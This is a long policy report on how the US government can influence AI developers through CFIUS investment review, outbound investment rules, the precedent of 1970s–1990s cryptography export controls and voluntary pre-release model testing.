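The government can review a foreign investment in an American AI company, attach conditions to it, block it, or make the investor sell years later. It does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury chairs. Separate rules limit American investment in AI companies in China and a few other countries. Neither power gives officials much influence over a developer funded by Americans. The best-documented AI cases before CFIUS involved chip makers, and there is no public record of the committee blocking a stake in a frontier developer.

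### Which investments CFIUS can review

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, but for years no law let the government stop a foreign purchase on security grounds alone. Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* traces the current power to block such purchases to 1987, when Japan's Fujitsu tried to buy the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Fujitsu gave up under political pressure, and opponents of the deal complained that officials could not have prevented it. Congress gave the president that power in 1988 by adding section 721, which does not expire, to the Defense Production Act.

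For thirty years section 721 covered only deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The regulations define control broadly. According to the eCFR's *Control*, it can come from a dominant minority of the votes, a board seat, a special share or a contract, even if the owner never uses it. A 2018 law extended section 721 to some smaller stakes, and the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put that change into effect.

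A minority stake now counts if the American company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gets something beyond ordinary shares. FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a copy of the regulation, lists what that something can be:

- access to important technical information that the company has not made public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe meetings;
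- a say, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data.

The regulation sets no minimum percentage. A foreign fund that buys 1 percent of a covered AI developer and sends an observer to board meetings is subject to review, while one that buys 5 percent and gets only shares and a dividend normally is not.

Whether an AI developer deals in critical technology depends mostly on export controls, because the definition is drawn partly from the export control lists. The unenforced control on model weights probably made some developers critical technology companies until BIS removed it in November 2026. The definition also includes emerging technologies controlled under the 2018 export control law. Lutnick cited that part of the law in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic, so the letter arguably made Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 critical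 technologies for 18 days.

Personal data is a steadier basis for review. Treasury & Risk's *Treasury Dept. Enacts Final Rules on Foreign Investment* (2020) describes a test that covers companies holding specific types of sensitive data on more than a million US residents. Those types include health information, which people often share with chatbots, so a developer that stores the conversations of millions of American users would probably qualify. In 2020, CFIUS made the Chinese company Kunlun sell Grindr, a dating app whose users could list their HIV status, reportedly because of the data it held.

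The Treasury has never set a fixed definition of "national security" for these reviews. Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer, told Treasury & Risk that the department had resisted requests from trade groups for a narrow definition.

### When investors have to file

Most filings are voluntary. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires one in two situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes. First, an investor must file if a single foreign government holds a substantial interest in it and it is buying a substantial interest in a covered American company. The eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 49 percent of the votes in the investor and 25 percent of the votes in the company. Second, the parties must file if the company makes a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor.

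A Gulf state fund seeking 5 percent of a frontier developer and a board observer would not have to file with CFIUS merely because a government owns it, since that rule applies only to stakes of at least 25 percent. It would have to file if BIS required a license to send the developer's technology to the fund's home country. When BIS tightens its lists, more investments therefore require a filing without any new law. A technology's status is assessed no later than the signing of a binding agreement, so Lutnick's letter of 12 June would not have affected an investor that had already signed one with Anthropic.

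Foreigners can also invest in AI developers through funds run by American managers. CFIUS cannot review such an investment if the foreigner cannot control the fund, see the developer's technical information or take part in its decisions. One example in the eCFR is a limited partner that sits on a fund's advisory board but has none of those powers. A Gulf state can therefore own an indirect stake in an AI company without CFIUS review.

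### From review to forced sale

A full review takes up to 45 days, an investigation up to 45 more, and the president then normally has 15 days to decide, for a total of up to 105 days, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. Companies often need longer because they withdraw and refile while they negotiate. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total in 2025. The delay could hurt an AI developer more than the conditions if it has promised the money to a chip supplier.

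Section 721 lets CFIUS negotiate or impose conditions on any party to a deal, including the American company. In 2025, these conditions included keeping certain facilities and equipment in the United States, limiting who could see certain technology, and appointing a government-approved director or security officer. Some companies had to consult officials before making certain business decisions, or assure the government of continued supply for a set period.

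Conditions on a foreign investment in an AI developer could include storing weights only on American machines, keeping the investor's engineers out of the laboratory and promising to keep serving the Pentagon. A supply promise wouldn't remove limits on use like the ones Anthropic defended in February 2026, but it would address a military customer's fear of being cut off. The law requires conditions to address a risk arising from the foreign deal, so officials can't use a small investment to rewrite a developer's safety policy. But a company that wants its money soon has little reason to dispute whether a condition meets that requirement.

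If conditions on a deal won't solve the problem, CFIUS can refer the case to the president, who may block the deal or order the investor to sell. The president can do this long after a deal closes. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cites a July 2025 order in which President Trump gave the Chinese company Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video display equipment that Suirui had acquired in 2020. A closed deal is protected from later review only if the parties filed with CFIUS and it cleared the deal. Even then, CFIUS can reopen the case if the parties misled the committee or materially breached their agreement with it.

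Courts can give companies only limited help, because Section 721 bars them from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but did not question the president's judgment about the risk.

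CFIUS reviews rarely stop a deal. Investors filed 207 full notices in 2025. CFIUS cleared 15 of them with an agreement, the parties abandoned seven after the committee objected or proposed terms they would not accept, and the president prohibited two deals. The bans and those seven withdrawals make up about 4 percent of notices. The committee also looked at thousands of deals that nobody had reported to it, opened 62 inquiries and asked for nine filings.

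### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025, although Japan is a close ally. In April Trump ordered a new review, and in June he let the deal go ahead on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

The agreement committed Nippon to invest about $11 billion by 2028. It also gave the US government a golden share, a single share that pays nothing but carries a veto over listed decisions. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to reduce the promised investment, change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or shift production or jobs abroad. The veto also covers some plant closures and some decisions on trade, labor and foreign sourcing. The president can also appoint one independent director.

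In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan within weeks. Press reports said Lutnick had warned the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block it.

Most of these vetoes protect jobs and steelmaking in the United States and have little to do with the usual worry that a foreign owner will take secrets or sabotage supplies. Government lawyers could still defend them, because section 721 tells CFIUS to consider domestic production needed for defense. No court has tested that argument, since both companies accepted the terms after a year and a half of waiting, which gave them strong reason to agree. The law firm O'Melveny now suggests that clients ask whether a foreign investor would accept giving the government an economic stake, governance rights or a veto over strategic decisions, and whether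 officials might use the review as leverage in trade talks with the investor's country.

For an AI developer, the equivalent could be a veto over publishing weights, building a training cluster abroad or retiring a model that the military uses. Such a veto would give the state more control than anything in the 2023 reporting mandate. But Nippon was buying a whole company and would have lost the deal if it had refused the veto. No foreign buyer is trying to take over a frontier developer, and a fund that wanted 3 percent would probably give up its board rights, or walk away, before the developer had to accept a presidential veto.

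### Gulf money in American AI

The Gulf states have oil wealth and cheap energy, and they want to own part of the AI industry. Abu Dhabi launched MGX, an investment company backed by its sovereign wealth fund, in March 2024. According to Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok* (2025), MGX has become a major source of capital for AI computing and joined Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake in the deal to put TikTok under US control. Aroko, a newsletter, reported in July 2026 that MGX held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and had closed a fund of about $49 billion.

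Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, sold its shares in the AI chip startup Rain AI after the US government reportedly told it to. The fund had been a lead investor in a $25 million round in 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed the startup. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had reviewed the investment and told the fund to unwind it. The amount was tiny by industry standards, and the government never publicly explained its objection. A plausible reason is that Washington was trying to keep AI chips from China, and the Gulf states had close commercial ties there.

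In another case, the companies restructured the investment. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with former Chinese partners, agreed to buy shares in Cerebras, an American company that makes very large AI chips and also trains models. G42 was Cerebras's main customer, accounting for 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. The CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's plan to sell shares to the public. The companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and in March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared it. A report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee criticizes the approval, citing fears that American AI technology could reach China through the United Arab Emirates. The change reduced G42's formal power, but G42 may still have influence over Cerebras as a major customer.

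When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8 percent stake in Anthropic in early 2024, Anthropic itself ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to press reports. An arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest part of the stake for about $500 million. The shares carried no voting rights, so CFIUS probably had little to review.

Anthropic became less selective about investors as its costs rose. In a memo leaked in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments and wanted the investors to have a purely financial role. That role would limit their influence over the company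 and keep most such investments outside CFIUS's authority.

All this is hard to judge because the law generally requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that anyone filed. CFIUS may have reviewed Gulf stakes in frontier developers and cleared them, with or without conditions, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

### A fast lane for favored investors

Some critics think the system now does more to speed up investment by friendly foreign investors than to stop hostile ones. The Senate Banking Committee's minority staff point to the Known Investor pilot, a Treasury program that collects information from selected foreign investors in advance to speed up their later filings. The Treasury announced it on 8 May 2025, days after a $2 billion deal involving MGX, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. The Emirates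 had reportedly long lobbied for faster approvals.

The timing looks bad, but it is weaker evidence than the staff imply. Trump had called for a fast track in a February 2025 policy, more than two months before that deal. The policy covered allies generally, and the U.S. Treasury Department later asked the public how the program should work (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

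The share of notices that CFIUS cleared only with a mitigation agreement, its term for conditions, fell from 23 percent in 2022 to about 7 percent in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. But the committee also cleared only 66 percent of short-form declarations in 2025, down from 78 percent a year earlier. Emirati investors filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, compared with 87 from China and 60 from Japan, and their yearly total fell slightly over the period. These figures don't show favoritism, but fewer conditions do give officials fewer chances to shape what an American company does.

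Fast-track approval can still be a source of pressure, because an investor that expects it could lose that advantage by backing a company the White House dislikes. The pressure would be hard to detect or challenge, because the investor would just put its money somewhere else.

### American money in foreign AI

The outbound investment rules govern American investors who put money into foreign technology companies. Biden ordered them in August 2023 in Executive Order 14105, which rested on an emergency declared under IEEPA, the sanctions law. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, Hong Kong and Macau. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that, unlike under CFIUS, officials do not review deals one by one. Investors must work out for themselves whether the rule bans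 a deal, requires them to notify the Treasury, or does neither.

For AI, whether an American can invest in a Chinese company depends on what its system is for and how much computation went into training it. The rule bans investment in a company that develops a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 mandate's reporting threshold for American developers. An American could invest in a company whose model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what outside researchers estimate for DeepSeek's V3, but would have to notify the Treasury, normally no later than 30 days after the deal closed. The rule would ban the investment if the system was meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use.

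In December 2025, Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The COINS Act added a Title VIII to the Defense Production Act, alongside the three older titles still in force, so the program no longer depends on an emergency declaration. It extended the restrictions to more countries, and to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons and vehicles. Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* reports that the law authorized $150 million for the program.

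The regulations that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 cover nearly all commercial AI development in the listed countries, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains. The draft sounds as if it concerns only the most advanced systems because the administration had just ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

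| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Rule proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned AI investments | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ for mainly biological data), or of systems for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Developers of any AI system |
| AI investments needing only notification | Models above 10²³ operations, and some other systems, such as those for cybersecurity or controlling robots | None |
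| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Publicly traded shares | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

The COINS Act let the Treasury set technical limits for both banned and notifiable AI investments, but the department chose to ban them all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The current rule has produced only about 100 notifications in 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). It may have already discouraged most investors, or many deals may not have been reported to the Treasury. Comments on the draft are due by 7 December 2026, and Congress set March 2027 as the deadline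 for a final rule. The current rule applies until then.

The draft would also close a gap that came up in 2025, when the press reported that the Treasury had asked about the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese founders. Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so investors could argue that it did not develop AI. Under the draft, extending the abilities of someone else's model could count as development.

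The rules would have little direct effect on American frontier developers, because these companies do hardly any business in China and the rules do not restrict what they build at home. They might gain, since Chinese competitors would lose access to American venture money. The exception is a company with its headquarters in the United States but its main business in China. Under the draft, it could count as Chinese, and American investors would then be barred from investing in it.

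### How much leverage over a developer?

Foreign investors matter to frontier developers because frontier models are so expensive to build. MGX's $49 billion fund could have covered the entire $30 billion round that Anthropic raised in February 2026. Few private investors can invest that much, so a government that can delay or block sovereign investment has some influence over who can afford to build the next generation of models.

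But developers have other sources of money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions of dollars in them without needing CFIUS's approval. Developers can also offer foreign funds shares without board seats or technical access, as Anthropic set out to do. Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, a foreign fund can buy a small passive holding like any other investor. A developer may get a somewhat lower price for its shares in these ways, but it would lose much more from an export control letter that shut off its newest model.

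Even a forced sale mostly hurts the investor. When Prosperity7 sold its shares, Rain AI did not have to return the $25 million. An inquiry could still hurt the company, for example by frightening other investors days before a funding round closed. The committee can look back at any unreported foreign stake within its authority, so a company that has taken foreign money still faces this risk even if it raises money only at home from now on.

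Developers may be more exposed to government pressure through their data centers than through their own shareholders. Newsio reports that the foreign investor MGX joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which operates across North and South America. If CFIUS attached conditions to such a purchase, they could affect every developer that rented space there, including those with no foreign shareholders. But the conditions would have to address risks from the foreign owner, so the government could not easily use them to punish one tenant.

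The US government could also become an investor itself, which would not require a foreign deal. Deutscher (2026) reported that possibility in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Aroko reports that on 2 July OpenAI suggested giving 5 percent of its equity to an American sovereign wealth fund, although the administration's plan to create one had stalled some weeks earlier. A developer that offers shares voluntarily can bargain over the rights that come with them, which Nippon could hardly do once Biden had blocked its purchase.

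## What happened when the government tried to control cryptography?

The US government tried for more than twenty years to limit what civilians could publish and sell in cryptography, the science of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. By January 2000 it had dropped most of those limits. Emil Michael cited the limits in October 2026 as a precedent for using export controls on AI companies, but researchers, software companies and judges had weakened them long before. The disputes are the closest earlier test of state power over a civilian information technology. They suggest that officials would struggle to control published model weights, but would find training and paid access much easier to control.

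### A warning letter in 1977

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA later acknowledged in an internal history that it had regarded the technique as classified, although the two men had developed it without access to classified work.

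In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the NSF had looked into the question nearly two years earlier and learned that no directive covered research. The NSA officials said they would have to get a law passed.

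That summer, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the society and the speakers might be prosecuted under the arms export laws, because the State Department licensed exports of cryptographic devices and data as munitions. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) describes the letter as treating a scientific paper like an export of nuclear weapons.

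A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman's group that it could lawfully publish, and the symposium went ahead. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

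In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The office thought a review system with precise standards and proper safeguards might be lawful. The department never published the opinion, but a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with it and that you hire lawyers for opinions "that will support the positions you have taken".

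### Two inventors under secrecy orders

In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets defense agencies stop inventors from disclosing the contents of a patent application. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device with NSF money, and a university foundation had applied for a patent. On 21 April Davida received a secrecy order that threatened him with prison.

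The order was almost impossible to obey because it required Davida to name the people he had sent his technical report to, and his department might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of a leak. After the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and then the *New York Times* reported the story, the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Inman blamed a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in the open literature. The House Committee on Government Operations saw a more basic mistake. It read the Act as allowing only the agency with a property interest in an invention to ask for secrecy, and here that was the NSF.

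Inman personally approved the other order, on a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones that Carl Nicolai and two partners had designed. According to an NSA memorandum that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's researchers and code-making staff both opposed the order, partly because the technique was already public, while the operations staff wanted it. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

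Nicolai accused the NSA of planning to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the secrecy order on his scrambler in October 1978. He and his partners received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the episode had been good advertising for the scrambler.

No court ruled on either order. The inventors won through publicity, and the NSA then required a board of senior staff to agree before it could request another order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

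### Voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted more legal power. He told *Science* in 1978 that the NSA would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's over nuclear information, and in a speech three months later he called the government's legal resources in this area "sparse". Congress did not expand them.

The agency tried to use research funding instead. In 1980 it reviewed an NSF grant proposal by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, and decided that publishing the probable results would harm national security. Inman telephoned Adleman and offered to have the NSA pay for the work. Adleman objected because he did not know what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused. The NSF funded him that December but required him to send it any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to sixty days for a decision.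 The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected that wording for Ronald Rivest, another RSA inventor, and negotiated different terms.

Meanwhile a nine-member group under the American Council on Education, looking for a compromise on publication, considered and rejected compulsory review. It recommended a voluntary system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, and would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the result. Davida was the only member to dissent, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

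By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in two, which the agency and the authors resolved together. Wallerstein credits this partly to the field's small size, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and partly to the NSA's expertise. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argued that the system had failed and that Congress should legislate.

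The researchers had also negotiated without knowing how weak the government's legal position was. As late as September 1980, the group's public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not restrain themselves voluntarily. BIS put similar pressure on AI developers in 2026 to join a voluntary testing program.

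### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption. American companies could legally sell strong encryption at home, but exporting it required a State Department license, which the government would not grant for products it could not break. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, explain that many manufacturers didn't want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere. A classified 1992 FBI report went further, arguing for a ban on encryption that the police could not read in real time.

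In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The chip used a strong secret cipher, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. As an inducement, the administration would let companies export the chip freely. It called the scheme "a voluntary program" (quoted in ACM 1994, a report for a society of computer scientists).

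When two Clipper phones began a call, they agreed on a temporary 80-bit key. Each chip then sent a 128-bit message containing its serial number, the temporary key encrypted with a key unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police with a court order could unlock the message with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number. Two agencies each held half of that chip's unique key, and the police could combine the halves to recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

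Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in 1994 using a sample device that the NSA had given him. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that a receiving chip would not work without a valid message from the other side, but could check the message only by its checksum. A random message had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a user could keep generating them until the chip accepted one. At ten attempts a second, this would take a little under two hours on average. The sender could then use the strong cipher, and the police would have a meaningless message.

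NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic objective and was still the only one of its kind. That was a fair defense, because few criminals would bother to work around Clipper when they could use other encryption. But if so, the program would not catch careful criminals anyway.

The Clipper chip's bigger problem was that hardly anyone bought it. AT&T had planned to sell an encrypted phone without a back door in 1992. The NSA persuaded it to switch to Clipper, which had one, and the government promised to buy a significant quantity. AT&T recalled the original model. No other company made a full Clipper product. The phones cost over $1,000 each, and *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* says the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for more than ten years.

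Public opposition was also strong. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that a federal advisory board passed two critical resolutions in June 1993 and that a petition drew over 50,000 responses. EFF, a digital rights group that also campaigned against the chip, considers the chip defunct by 1996, although officials kept promoting other forms of key escrow.

Jarvis and Martin argue that the decisive reason the wider policy failed was the industry's warning that it would hurt American technology companies abroad, since a foreign bank had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. They interviewed only about a dozen of the 55 people they approached, and some of those interviewed had reputations to protect. Earlier scholars gave more weight to Congress, whose members were ready to loosen the rules themselves. The two explanations are compatible because the companies were lobbying Congress.

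### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He said he had shared it only with Americans, but copies soon spread around the world over the internet.

US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, into whether someone had exported PGP without a license. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged the investigation to clear the way for Clipper, but their only evidence is the timing. The government could not prohibit Americans from sharing PGP with one another. But if it had established that putting a program online was an export, it could have stopped almost anyone from publishing encryption software. Federal officials would face the same question of whether posting online is exporting if they tried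 to stop a developer from uploading model weights.

The investigation made PGP famous. In 1995 the MIT Press published its source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a printed book, which anyone could carry abroad and scan back into a computer. In January 1996 federal prosecutors in California closed the case without charges and gave no reason. The investigation had put Zimmermann at risk of prison for about three years, but it had not recovered any copies of PGP.

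### Bernstein and the status of source code

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to show that the export rules made no sense. The government let people export hash functions, which are used to check whether data has changed, so he wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption tool. The State Department ruled that he needed a license to publish it. In February 1995 he sued with EFF's support.

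Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they set no deadline for licensing decisions and did not let a court review them. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules in November 1996, and in 1997 Patel found those rules unconstitutional too.

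A federal appeals court panel upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it never became binding precedent. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. In 2003 she dismissed it because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

Other courts were divided. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a disk containing source code from Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that had already sold over 1,500 copies overseas. The State Department refused, and in March 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit because he thought national security exports were a political question. In April 2000 another appeals court sided with Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still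 stands, but under it the government can still regulate what the code does when it runs.

### How the export rules loosened

Longer keys are stronger because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 EFF built a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second and used it to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key, the usual limit for exported software earlier in the decade, in about 12 seconds.

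| Date | Change to the export rules |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | Americans may take encryption software abroad for their own use |
| December 1996 | Companies may export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promise to develop a way for the government to recover keys |
| Late 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones to banks and some other industries |
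| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products of any strength after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries, and anyone may publish free source code after notifying the government |

EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* joked that the 1996 exemption meant Americans no longer had to register as arms dealers to travel with a laptop.

The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000 for several reasons. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so American controls mostly sent customers to foreign sellers. A majority of the House had cosponsored a bill to end most of the restrictions, and the Bernstein case could have led to a broad ruling against the government. By acting first, officials kept the licensing system and avoided a defeat that might have limited export controls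 on other technology.

### Did the government keep access by quieter means?

The government lost its public campaigns, but some of its private ones were much more successful. From 1945 to 1975, RCA and ITT, which together handled about 70 percent of international telegrams, gave the Army's codebreakers and later the NSA access to their customers' messages. The House Committee on Government Operations attributes this access to a plan the Army put into effect in August 1945, and the public learned of it only thirty years later.

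The NSA also helped shape the national encryption standard of 1977. A Senate committee found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. In October 1994, as the Clipper chip was failing, Congress passed a law that required telephone companies to build networks that police could wiretap. The law did not require them to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves. From 1970 the CIA, at first jointly with West German intelligence, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged code machines to more than 100 governments.

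Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program that spent about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products. The leak also led NIST to drop a random number generator that researchers suspected the NSA had weakened. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys allowed under the failed export rules, because programmers had never removed support for them.

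All this complicates the claim that the technologists won, but most of it gave the government access to messages, which is a narrower power than control. The NSA could read telegrams without deciding what RCA sold, and it could not stop Bernstein from publishing. AT&T's encrypted phone is the main exception, because the government got the company to withdraw it without any law requiring that.

Apple resisted the same kind of pressure in 2016. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses, and it imposed delays between guesses. Without those protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes. On 16 February, under the same 1789 law that the government was using in New York, a magistrate judge in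 California ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections.

Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone, and most of the large technology companies supported it in court. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay. A week later it dropped the case because an outside company had found a way in, so the legal question stayed open. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an FBI unit chief had known a contractor was about 90 percent of the way to a solution, which suggests that the government may go to court even when it has other options.

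### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Zimmermann wrote PGP largely alone on an ordinary computer. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 mandate, would take a single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second about 3,200 years. A developer therefore needs tens of thousands of such chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. Officials can find all of these, so a government that wants to stop a training run knows where to go, as it never did with encryption software.

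The advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes its weights, because anyone can then copy the model as easily as people copied PGP. Wallerstein's conditions for paper review also suggest where controls on AI might work. Too many people publish AI research for one agency to read every paper, but a few companies release a handful of frontier models a year, so reviewing those models is practical.

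The argument that customers would turn to foreign products helped defeat the Clipper chip, and AI companies can make a weaker version of it. Chinese laboratories publish capable models, so American restrictions can send customers to them. But the best AI chips depend heavily on American technology, which gives Washington some control over foreign competitors that it did not have over programmers who wrote encryption software in Europe.

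Courts would probably help developers less than they helped Bernstein. He could publish his program as text for other people to read, but nobody reads model weights, and at 1,000 numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages. Delay would also hurt developers more. Bernstein waited more than four years for an appeals court ruling that the court then withdrew, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. Anthropic got out of the June 2026 export controls by negotiating.

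The software industry of the 1990s was large and mostly united, and its customers wanted the same thing it did. Apple could count on its rivals' support in 2016 because an order against one phone maker threatened all of them, and no rival could gain much by complying. Frontier AI developers have far more money than Zimmermann or Bernstein had, but they compete for government contracts. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, it was already dealing with three of the company's rivals.

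The government can't build a frontier model without the companies that already build them, which gives those companies one advantage that the cryptographers lacked. The NSA employed some of the world's best codebreakers and did not need Davida's device or Zimmermann's program, so it lost nothing by trying to suppress them.

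## What replaced the mandate after it was revoked?

No federal rule has required AI developers to report their training runs since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government still learns about new models because the main developers let officials test them. For some models, officials now learn more than they would have under the mandate, because they can examine the model itself before release instead of reading the company's account of it. Companies give this access voluntarily, but since June 2026 they have known that the Commerce Department is willing to take a model off the market.

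### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of NIST, to test advanced models and write guidance. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year it had published results from tests it ran with its British counterpart on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

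The agreements survived the revocation because they rested on the companies' consent, not on the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Testing a model also reveals little about the company's next training run, the size of its clusters or how well it guards the weights, all of which the 2023 mandate covered.

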